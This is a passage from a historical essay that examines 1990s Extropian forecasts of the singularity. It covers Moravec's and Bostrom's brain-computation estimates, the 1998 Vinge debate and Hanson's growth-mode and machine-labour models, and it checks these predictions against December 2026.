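Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey wrote the FAQ's answer on the singularity. They began with a feedback loop between population and technology, like Kremer's, but expected progress to slow as it approached fundamental limits such as the speed of light. Technology must therefore advance fastest at some point, which they called the singularity because it happens only once in history.

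A small change to the hyperbolic equation describes such a course. Let x be the level of technology and L the highest level that nature allows:

dx/dt = k·x²·(1 − x/L)

While x is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly hyperbolic. As x approaches L, the factor falls towards zero and progress slows to a stop. Progress is fastest when x is two-thirds of L, so a third of all possible technology would still be undeveloped at the singularity.

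Unlike a runaway, this course has a finite top speed, and nothing breaks down when technology reaches it. The definition also requires no superhuman mind and no minimum speed. If technology has any limit, progress must be fastest at some time, even if that time is unremarkable. The important questions are therefore how fast progress would be at its peak and when the peak would come.

Eder and McCluskey contrasted this with Vinge's horizon of prediction, which they expected to recede as people approached it. Their own version has a drawback too, because nobody could be sure the fastest moment had come until progress had been slowing for some time.

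For the date, Hibbert and colleagues gave "about the year 2035" as the most common guess. The strongest argument for it concerned computers alone. It runs:

1. A brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and each synapse can fire 1,000 times a second. That makes 10¹⁷ bits per second.
2. A personal computer of 1998 handled about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits per second, and a hundred of them cost as much as hiring one engineer. Together they fell short of one brain by a factor of about 50,000.
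3. Computing per dollar doubled every two years, so sixteen doublings, or 32 years, would close the gap.

This calculation gives 2030, five years before the common guess. It also assumes that hardware with the brain's raw speed will think as well as a brain. The only date calculated is for the arrival of cheap machine intelligence, which makes it an odd argument for a singularity defined by progress in general.

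Members of the list never agreed on what "singularity" meant. Anders Sandberg, in a definition reprinted by Nanotechnology Now, wrote that nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading would all drive the change. In 2002 another member described the singularity as technology advancing faster than people could understand it. Yudkowsky (2002) objected that it "*is* IA and AI, by definition" (IA is intelligence amplification).

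### Liberty, risk and Goertzel's criticism

Most Extropians feared government more than technology. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described a group of programmers, philosophy graduates and scientists who dreamed of a free state without tax collectors. Max More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he rejected central control by experts because no group of them could understand a whole economy. He wanted societies to try many solutions at once and keep those that worked.

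Trial and error is a good policy when a failed experiment does only local damage. The damage from Drexler's replicators might spread, and one careless or hostile group could then harm everyone. More later proposed a Proactionary Principle, which asks people to weigh the losses from blocking a technology as well as the harms from allowing it. He meant it as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which favours holding a technology back until its makers can show that it is safe. In a comment at Roots of Progress, he called the precautionary principle "disastrous". Weighing both sides is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do when one possible result is human extinction.

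Goertzel shared the movement's hopes for technology and its irritation with laws against experimenting on one's own body, but he objected to combining those hopes with a libertarianism that lacked compassion. His main example was a 1993 interview in which Moravec called the social and economic effects of robots "largely irrelevant", since people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. Goertzel also recalled suggesting on the list that compassion was a universal value. He received some abuse and a few refutations in the style of the novelist Ayn Rand, and then the members returned to their earlier discussion.

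Goertzel admitted that Moravec was playing devil's advocate and that More hoped for benevolent superhumans. One interview and one exchange of emails are weak evidence about such a large movement. But Goertzel also complained more generally that libertarians claim free markets will spread the benefits to the poor but spend little time showing how. This omission matters more if machines can do all the work, because people without property would have nothing left to sell.

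He thought the Extropians were "very unlikely to acquire the power" to impose their ideas. The organisation itself never gained that power, but More wrote at Roots of Progress that Silicon Valley later gave millions to groups that grew out of the movement.

### The forecasts in 2026

| Forecast | Date given | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No disease, indefinite life expectancy, homes across the solar system (FM-2030, 1981) | About 2010 | Failed |
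| Molecular nanotechnology (Krieger, 1990s) | In 10 years at the earliest, more likely 20 or 25 | Failed |
| People still alive can "coast to immortality" (FM-2030, 1989) | 2030 | Open, but unlikely |
| The singularity begins (Eder and McCluskey) | About 2035 | Open |
| Medicine, teaching and banking at a distance (FM-2030, 1970s) | None | True |
| Electronic cash (Finney, 1993) | None | True since 2009 |
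| Revival of frozen patients | None | Open |
| Human brain emulation | Various | Open; researchers have mapped the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain |

The successes are nearly all in computing and communication. Mahmag's *FM2030- Esfandiari* credits FM-2030's book *Telespheres* with anticipating services that hundreds of millions of people now use. Digital cash is the movement's most direct achievement. Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency* reports that Max More took the idea of money without governments from the economist Friedrich Hayek and the idea of money without surveillance from the cryptographer David Chaum. Bitcoin fits Hayek's idea better than Chaum's, because no government issues it but anyone can read the record of payments. More credits Finney and other Extropians with creating Bitcoin. Finney received the first payment, but Bitcoin's inventor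 used a pseudonym and nobody has established who it was.

Progress with physical things has been slower. In his December 2024 essay *Talking to My 1980 Self About the Future*, More reports "basically zero progress in extending maximum lifespan", though global life expectancy has risen by ten years since 1980. The longest life on record is still that of a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 aged 122. There is no Moon base, but by More's figures, getting a kilogram into orbit costs about a forty-fourth of what it cost on the Space Shuttle.

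Max More blames much of the disappointment on regulation. This may explain part of the slowdown in new drugs, but it doesn't explain the lack of assemblers, since no government banned them and several spent heavily on nanotechnology, mostly on new materials. Krieger credited a better explanation to Tim May, another member, who thought the main barrier was finding a profitable use for each intermediate step, so that sales could pay for the next. Chipmakers had such uses at every stage, but a clumsy protein robot arm would have had few buyers.

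More and the writer Giulio Prisco, who met on the list in the 1990s, have since drawn opposite conclusions from the progress of AI. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco recalls finding the old timelines unrealistic, but AI has made him far more optimistic about all the Extropian technologies. More has become more cautious. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon, and expects regulation and culture to slow the adoption of whatever they produce. In 2024 he wrote that AI was not very good at mathematics, but within two years AI systems were proving famous conjectures. Unlike a proof, however, a treatment for ageing would need clinical trials.

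## Moravec and Bostrom: dating human-level machines from computer hardware

The Extropian FAQ got its one calculated date by comparing a brain with a computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, had been making this comparison since the 1970s. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does.
2. Extend the past trend in computing power per dollar.
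3. Find the year when the trend reaches the estimate, at a price somebody would pay.

The result is a date for hardware. It becomes a date for intelligent machines only if the software is ready by then.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he wrote robot vision programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave these figures:

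- The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
- The retina handles about ten images per second, which makes a billion (10⁹) instructions per second.
- By volume the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

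A personal computer of 1997 could perform a little over 10⁸ instructions per second, about a millionth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Closing that gap would take twenty doublings. In Moravec's data, computing per dollar had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Twenty doublings would therefore end in 2037, 2027 or 2017, depending on which pace continued. Moravec expected a machine with the brain's power to cost about $1,000 before 2030.

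He had made lower estimates before. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10¹³, a figure he repeated in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991). He expected a supercomputer costing $10 million to reach that power before 2010, and a home computer costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that his first estimate, in 1974, was only 10¹². In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he thought engineers could close the gap in ten years and reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

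Moravec's date for human-level machines moved from the 1980s to the 2020s mainly because he changed his mind about how expensive the computer could be. In the 1970s he had imagined a national project costing a few billion dollars, but by 1988 he was basing his forecast on a home computer. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the price of a given amount of computing takes about thirteen doublings, or twenty years, to fall from $10 million to $1,000. Raising the estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold adds only ten years.

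### Bostrom's range and his case for the software

Nick Bostrom used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower figure. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper he first wrote in 1997, got the upper figure by counting signals between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10¹⁷

(The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded down.) The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom gave these dates for its successors:

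| Operations per second | Doublings needed | If power doubles every 12 months | If it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16 | 2015 | 2024 |

Some of these dates are a year or two later than the arithmetic gives. He also allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use machines that large.

Bostrom based his software forecast on neuroscience. He argued that the cortex starts out as fairly general tissue and organises itself by learning. When experimenters rerouted visual nerves in newborn ferrets, the part of the brain that normally handles sound became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the genes specify so little, an engineer might need only a few learning rules and a rough initial structure. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in fifteen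 years, by about 2012.

The ferret experiments are good evidence that one part of the cortex can take over another's function, but much weaker evidence that the learning rules are simple enough to discover in fifteen years.

Bostrom expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI because AIs would help to build better AIs, and faster chips would make them think faster even without better software. One AI could also copy another's skills without repeating the training. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had meant to set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, which he thought less than 50 percent likely.

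### A general trend and a particular machine

This method connects broad acceleration with an AI takeoff, but it assumes less than either. It only requires computers to keep getting cheaper, for whatever reason, and most of the customers who paid for that progress had no interest in AI. The method still works if medicine and energy stagnate, and the hardware trend doesn't have to accelerate, since computing power per dollar that doubles at a steady rate will eventually reach any fixed target.

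In these forecasts, the takeoff comes after hardware trends have made a human-level machine possible, and it depends on a separate argument about AIs improving AIs. Someone could therefore accept Moravec's date and still expect slow progress afterwards. Yudkowsky expected a takeoff but denied that Moore's law could date it.

### How much computing is a brain worth?

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called his inference from the retina to the brain "a risky extrapolation". In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, specialised and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg's rough count of signals between groups of cortical neurons gave 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that his estimate could be wrong in either direction, because the retina might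 be more or less efficient than other brain tissue.

Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* gives an estimate of 10¹² to 10¹⁴, which agrees well with Moravec's. But Merkle also scaled up from the retina, so the agreement doesn't resolve Sandberg's objection.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its special chips did the work of a general computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, and a different fraction would have fitted a different estimate equally well. Chess also shows that better software can greatly reduce the hardware a task needs. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament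 against strong human players while examining about 20,000 positions per second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

The most thorough later review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. In his summary of the review, Carlsmith reports that the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and that neural networks which imitate it more fully imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations per second for the whole brain. But he thinks the average neuron fires at most about once a second, far less often than Bostrom assumed. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

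Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, points out that if computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the date by less than five years. But the estimates Kendiukhov cites run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵, a range that covers 57 years at the same pace.

### The hardware came on time

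| Forecast | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ for $10 million (Moravec, 1988) | Before 2010 | 2004, for about $6 million |
| 10¹³ for $1,000 (Moravec, 1988) | By 2030 | About 2017, on a graphics card |
| 10¹⁴ in the fastest supercomputer (Bostrom) | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ in the fastest supercomputer (Bostrom) | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| 10¹⁴ for $1,000 (Moravec, 1998) | Before 2030 | About 2025, on a graphics card, allowing for inflation |

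The 2004 machine was a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech. Bostrom recorded the 2005 success in a postscript on IBM's Blue Gene/L.

These are very good forecasts, but the later successes depended on a different kind of chip. A graphics card does many simple calculations at once, and the main processor of a home computer is still far slower. In the 1998 commentary, the engineer Dan Clemmensen argued that specialised hardware might bring brain-level power sooner than general-purpose computers would. Moravec agreed that such hardware sometimes helps and mentioned graphics chips as an example from outside AI.

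Supercomputers also became faster partly because governments spent more on them. In 1997 Bostrom cited a US order for a $94 million machine that would perform 3 × 10¹² operations per second. By Carlsmith's figures, Japan's Fugaku of 2020 performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and cost about $1 billion. Computing per dollar therefore doubled about every 20 months, slightly slower than in Bostrom's slower case.

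By 2026 the largest groups of AI chips can do more than 10²⁰ operations per second at the low precision that neural networks use. That is over a million times Moravec's estimate for a brain and over a thousand times Bostrom's upper estimate.

### Does ability follow from hardware?

Moravec argued from the history of AI that slow hardware had held the field back and that faster hardware would let it advance. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times as powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second, which he thought was roughly the power of an insect's brain. This was because AI laboratories had less and less money for computers and bought cheaper ones. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

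Robin Hanson doubted that this applied to AI as a whole. Many researchers had avoided the fields Moravec cited, such as vision and speech, because those fields obviously needed fast computers. These researchers worked instead on problems they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge, which faster machines would not supply. Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's theory, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

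Moravec replied with an example in which a thousand researchers on ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20. If ten researchers got nearly all the money instead, their computers would be powerful enough in year 14. But he didn't think ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck. So he accepted that AI needed more than hardware, but still held that hardware set the pace under the conditions of the time.

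Events over the next decade were evidence against the simplest version of the inference. Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, and Bostrom noted that year that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2012 neuroscientists had not worked out the brain's learning rules either. AI researchers succeeded instead with backpropagation, which trains a neural network by working backwards from its errors and adjusting each connection. Bostrom had written in 1998 that it "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons, but researchers have since used it to train networks with hundreds of billions of connections.

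Large trained models nevertheless give Moravec's main idea considerable support. Researchers kept much the same method, and the systems became far more capable as computing power grew. The models even acquired much of the general knowledge that Hanson's colleagues thought people would have to enter by hand. But to learn it they needed enormous quantities of human writing as well as computing power, and neither Moravec nor Bostrom included that requirement in his dates. Researchers also improved the method many times, so computing power doesn't account for all of the progress.

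The calculation also leaves out training. A brain estimate covers the hardware needed to run a finished mind, but creating one by machine learning takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needed about a billion times as many operations to train as to classify one picture. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would have taken a computer running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second about a hundred years.

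Moravec foresaw part of this. In the 1998 paper he expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on factory supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, and then copy the results into every robot. A machine a thousand times as fast as his brain estimate would have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks. Later models have used hundreds of times as many operations, which would have taken it decades. He didn't include the cost of the factory machine in his dates, and Bostrom's paper doesn't estimate training cost.

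Higher spending partly made up for this omission. Moravec assumed that nobody would devote a $20 million computer to making "one ersatz-human" when real people were so cheap. David Villa, another commentator, suggested that investors might pay anyway, to prove it could be done and to use the first machine to help build better ones. Moravec answered that too few people believed it would pay off. He was right about 1998, but companies now spend billions of dollars on computers for AI. One trained model can serve millions of customers, as Moravec's own point about copying implies.

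Moravec gave later dates for machines' abilities than for their hardware, though not consistently. *Mind Children* has a heading that predicts human equivalence in forty years, but the text under it is about computing power. In the 1998 commentary he wrote of working towards "AI around 2020". But in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots with roughly a lizard's intelligence by 2010 and a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He expected the early robots to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Of these, only robot vacuum cleaners were common in 2010.

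Moravec thought machines would get sight and movement first, in roughly the order that animals evolved them, and then combine them with reasoning. In the 1998 paper he compared advancing computers to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. Movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the highest peaks. AI systems can now do most theorem proving and hold long conversations on almost any subject. But engineers still can't build a robot that does all the ordinary work of a household, even with more than a million times the computing power he thought would match a brain. His forecast of 2040 for a machine that can both move and think like a person can't be judged yet.

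## Hanson and the 1998 debate: faster growth without an intelligence explosion

While Moravec and Bostrom tried to predict when the first human-level machines would arrive, the economist Robin Hanson asked what such machines would do to economic growth. In 1998 he concluded that the world economy might double every year or so, or even every few months, without any machine more intelligent than a person. That year he also organised a debate about Vinge's singularity, in which he was one of the main sceptics.

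Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that people had talked about the singularity thousands of times but rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people, including himself, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, but Good, Drexler, Moravec and Stent were among those who did not. Vinge answered the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' email list.

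### Could people understand superhuman minds?

The commentators most often attacked Vinge's claim that nobody could know what the world would be like after the singularity. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly about anything. Since people can think abstractly and already have sciences of computation and the mind, he saw little reason why a more capable mind could not explain itself to them.

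Hal Finney used a similar analogy to reach the opposite conclusion from Vinge's. Insects understand nothing, but their instincts are a rough model of the world. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is a useful prediction because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches do well around people without knowing anything about them. Finney thought people might likewise predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that affected them, even if they could not follow superhuman thought.

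This is a good argument against complete unknowability, but it offers little comfort. The insects that have done well include lice and cockroaches, and a butterfly's fear of large animals does not protect it when someone ploughs up its meadow.

Bostrom proposed using a superintelligence's values to make more specific predictions. Its builders would give it those values, deliberately or by mistake, and it would have the power to make the world fit them, so anyone who knew the values could predict roughly what it would do. But people may not know them, especially if the builders make a mistake. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to limits that would hold whatever values a machine had, such as the speed of light.

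After these exchanges Vinge reduced his position to two claims:

1. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of another few years of technical progress.
2. Once it exists, progress will take forms that are harder to understand than past advances, and different in kind.

### Would progress become explosive?

Hanson was most interested in speed, which neither claim addresses. Vinge originally argued that each superhuman mind would create a better one in less time than the last one took. Hanson objected that this assumes becoming 1 percent more intelligent never gets harder. People usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but additional schooling eventually brings smaller gains. Intelligence test scores had risen throughout the century without accelerating. Computers had also made engineers much more capable, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because their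 design problems had become harder.

Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything more intelligent. He argued that cognitive scientists already had human-level minds and had not found out how to make smarter ones. A very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people and companies.

On the email list, Hanson disputed that progress depends in any simple way on how fast minds run. He argued that economic growth had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years without brains becoming faster, and had changed little in the past century even though computers had become enormously faster. Finney answered that computers still did only a tiny share of the world's thinking, but would do most of it within a few decades if existing trends continued. If their problem-solving methods were as good as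 people's, they might then multiply the world's ability to solve problems thousands or billions of times.

Finney's answer addresses the evidence from computers, which could hardly have shown the effect of machine researchers before any existed. The long acceleration before computers is better evidence for Hanson's view, because it shows that growth can speed up for other reasons, such as the larger populations in Kremer's model. But it does not show that faster minds would add nothing. Hanson also replied that even if computing power determined growth and kept increasing at its usual pace, the economy would double only about every two years. He doubted that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

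Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff through finely distributed computer systems. The next most likely was no singularity at all, because software would become too complex to manage. He called giving such odds "really foolish" and did not offer a model of growth. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle", and complained that by a singularity Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That was a little unfair, since Vinge had given a reason to expect rapid change, the advantage of running simulations faster than brains can. But his argument can't establish whether the change would take weeks or decades.

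Hanson then pressed Yudkowsky, with whom he had argued in 1996, to say which past growth processes were relevant to the singularity. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't "know or care" about rapid economic growth. He expected particular events, such as the creation of a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. Hanson replied that computers were already that much faster than people at arithmetic, so the number meant little, and proposed measuring intelligence by the income it could earn.

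They were forecasting different things, because a superintelligence could exist for weeks before it affected economic statistics, and the economy could double every month without one.

### World history as three growth modes

Hanson based his own forecasts on economic growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued that no single technology was likely to cause explosive growth soon. To do so, it would have to greatly raise the return on the worst investment anyone still thought worth making, which means improving nearly every kind of capital. Free electricity would not be enough, he explained, because most of what consumers pay covers delivery. But he expected all new technologies together to bring very fast growth in about a century and a half.

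In the same month, he used a different method and got a much earlier date. In the announcement *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), he wrote that within about fifty years the economy might start doubling at intervals of one month to four years.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided economic history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. He used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated early output from population by assuming that people lived near subsistence for most of history. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with two newer population estimates.

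He combined the modes with a formula economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

output = (x^s + y^s)^(1/s)

Here x and y are the contributions of an old mode and a new one, each growing exponentially. If s is large, the economy switches abruptly to the faster mode. If s is close to 0, the change is very gradual. In a May 2000 revision, Hanson got the following results and added the growth of animal brains for comparison.

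| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Unknown | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | More than 9.2 |

The change to farming was abrupt (s = 2.4), which Hanson explained by competition between farmers and hunters for the same land and labour. The change to industry was very gradual (s = 0.094). Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farming in return. The table gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the economy was doubling only about every 15 years because, according to the fitted curve, it was still partway through this gradual change.

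A new mode may start as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling roughly once a century. Hanson took this as weak evidence that scientific ways of creating and spreading knowledge drove the industrial mode. By the same reasoning, computing could be the start of the next mode, since hardware had been doubling every one or two years for decades. But Hanson noted that most fast-growing parts of an economy slow down as the economy's size begins to limit them.

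### The date and speed of a fourth mode

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives the next mode a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If industry dominates from 2020 for as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next transition comes in 2067 or 2075. If it dominates for as many doublings as the growth of brains did, the transition comes in 2120.

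He also worked through an example in which the new mode first affects growth in 2041 and doubles output every 2.3 weeks. In that year, the growth rate is only 6 percent higher than before, so 3 percent growth would become about 3.2 percent. Six years later, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. When he announced a revision of the paper in March 2000, Hanson gave his message the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*

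This forecast depends on very few cases, since the record of world output contains only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The third speed-up comes from comparing the growth of brains with the growth of human population and output, which are different quantities. The doubling time for hunting depends mainly on two population estimates from before 10,000 BC.

The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of formula. Hanson fitted the same data with a plain sum of four exponentials, which had an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the version in the table. The sum gives a next doubling time between 18 days and four years, with possible transition dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore comes from Hanson's preferred formula, and the data give little reason to choose it over the sum.

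Hanson later changed the wording but kept the idea. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" doubling times of days. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he predicted that a 15-year doubling time would become 60 to 250 times shorter, or between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three months to three weeks. His stated range fits the 6.3-year figure better.

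### Testing the pattern

Hanson tested the two formulas using only data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the start of industry's dominance in 2060 instead of 2020. It gave nearly the same doubling time for the industrial mode, 6.4 years, so he concluded that the method predicts speeds better than dates. But industry had already begun by 1900, so he tested how well the formulas extend a transition under way, not whether they can predict a new one.

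A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in the farming era who knew only about the earlier modes. If he assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting, he would have predicted that industry would become dominant in about the year 3230, twelve centuries after the date in Hanson's table. His predicted speed, 3.7 or 6 years per doubling, would have been close to the actual one. This is some reason to trust Hanson's speed more than his date, but it is a single case.

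If the fitted curves had continued, output would have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019 under Hanson's preferred formula, and 2.4-fold under the sum of exponentials. It only doubled, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Growth was probably somewhat higher on De Long's measure, which gives more credit for new kinds of goods than ordinary statistics do. The economy has not moved noticeably towards doubling every six years. This counts against the formula that gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, but not against the possibility of another growth mode.

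Roodman fitted a hyperbola with random shocks to the same kind of history. In his equation the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, so r is 1.55 in the general growth equation. The median date for infinite output is 2047, though he doesn't believe output will become infinite. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or collapse.

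Hanson had also fitted a hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, far larger than the error of his own curves. But his curves have more adjustable constants, so they should fit better whether or not growth modes are real. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complained that Hanson and most others in this field never specify how random errors arise, so nobody can say rigorously which curve fits better. Roodman also knew of no simple theory that produces separate modes.

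Roodman nevertheless conceded that Hanson might be right about sudden accelerations. When he fitted his own equation to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than the equation could easily explain. Garfinkel thought that if growth was not hyperbolic, each era was most likely a hard-to-describe mess with a rough ceiling on growth. If so, the doubling times in Hanson's table are averages of very uneven periods and are little help in predicting what comes next.

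In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson proposed another check. If hunting was a single growth mode, human capacity should have grown fairly smoothly during it, apart from temporary disasters. He admitted that the data for that era were "pretty poor".

If Hanson's pattern continued indefinitely, growth would also reach infinity in a finite time. A mode with a two-week doubling time would last about sixteen weeks, and if each later mode were 150 times as fast as the one before, all the later modes together would last less than a day. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series of modes, and expected growth to meet physical limits within a few decades at most.

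### What happens when workers can be copied

The growth modes don't explain what could make the economy speed up again. Hanson supplied a possible cause in a separate model, which he announced ten days after the email debate ended. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, began with a standard equation for output:

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Hanson split labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines able to do the same work, such as AI programs or brain emulations.

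While such machines cost more than people, nobody builds them and U is zero. Output then grows at the rate

g = (a + α·h + γ·p)/(1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of technology, h is the growth rate of the population and p is the rate at which computers become cheaper. Once machines are cheap enough to compete with human workers, investors buy as many as they can profitably use, and the growth rate settles at

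g = (a + (α + γ)·p)/(1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology growing at 1 percent a year and the population at 1.5 percent. He assumed that computer prices would halve every two years, which makes p about 35 percent. The first formula gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, or a doubling every 16 years. The second gives 45 percent, or a doubling every 18 months.

The increase is tenfold because the numerator becomes five times as large and the denominator falls by about half. The numerator grows because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The denominator falls because the economy can now use its output to make more workers as well as more factories, and those workers produce still more output. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate, but a company could copy a trained machine whenever it had the hardware.

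If α, β and γ are each 20 percent higher, and technology grows more slowly so that the economy initially grows at the same rate, the doubling time falls below six months. This small adjustment has a large effect because it brings the fraction's denominator close to zero. The prediction that the economy will double in months is therefore much less certain than the prediction of a large speed-up.

Both predictions depend on the price of computers. If the price stopped falling when the machines arrived, the second formula would give growth of only 4.3 percent, the same as before. If that price halved every four years, the economy would double about every three years. So Hanson's speed-up requires something like Moore's law to continue, as well as human-level machines.

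### Faster growth without smarter machines

In the model, AI causes broad acceleration without an AI takeoff. A machine worker adds exactly as much to labour in the equation as a human worker does, and no machine has to be more intelligent than a person or design a better machine. The price of computers falls at the same rate however many machine workers there are, so the model leaves out the feedback that drives Good's and Solomonoff's explosions.

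Growth in Hanson's model comes from the combined spending of many investors who buy machines at market prices, so it also doesn't require one project to get far ahead of the rest. In the 1998 debate, Anders Sandberg argued that a small group would find it very hard to lead the world in every field, because new technology needs specialists from many fields. He added that the United States had been unable to keep nuclear weapons to itself. Neither argument rules out a runaway project, but Hanson's forecast doesn't depend on whether one is possible.

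In the model, human wages first rise and then fall. While machines do only a few jobs, they make the remaining human work more valuable. Once machines can do nearly everything, a person's wage can't stay above the cost of a machine that does the same job, so wages halve every two years along with computer prices. People who own shares in the machines become rich, while those whose only income is wages may be unable to support themselves.

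### Objections and replies

Some buyers may want a human waiter or musician even when machines are cheaper. Hanson calculated that if such jobs kept a fifth of labour's original weight in the equation, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages could keep rising.

Hanson also answered the objection that machines would not take over all jobs at once. In a second model, machines take over one kind of work after another as their costs fall, but he found that this could still happen quickly. Suppose jobs are ranked by how large an advantage people have over machines, and the advantage at the 75th percentile is three times that at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all kinds of job to doing three quarters in four years. This assumes that computer prices halve every two years and that output per person is already growing by 22 percent a year.

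Joe Jenkins, a member of the Extropians' list, asked why Hanson had assumed that the machines would be slaves. Hanson replied that he had not assumed this, and that his results were the same either way. In the model, investors must recover the cost of making a machine, either by owning it or by lending it the money for its creation.

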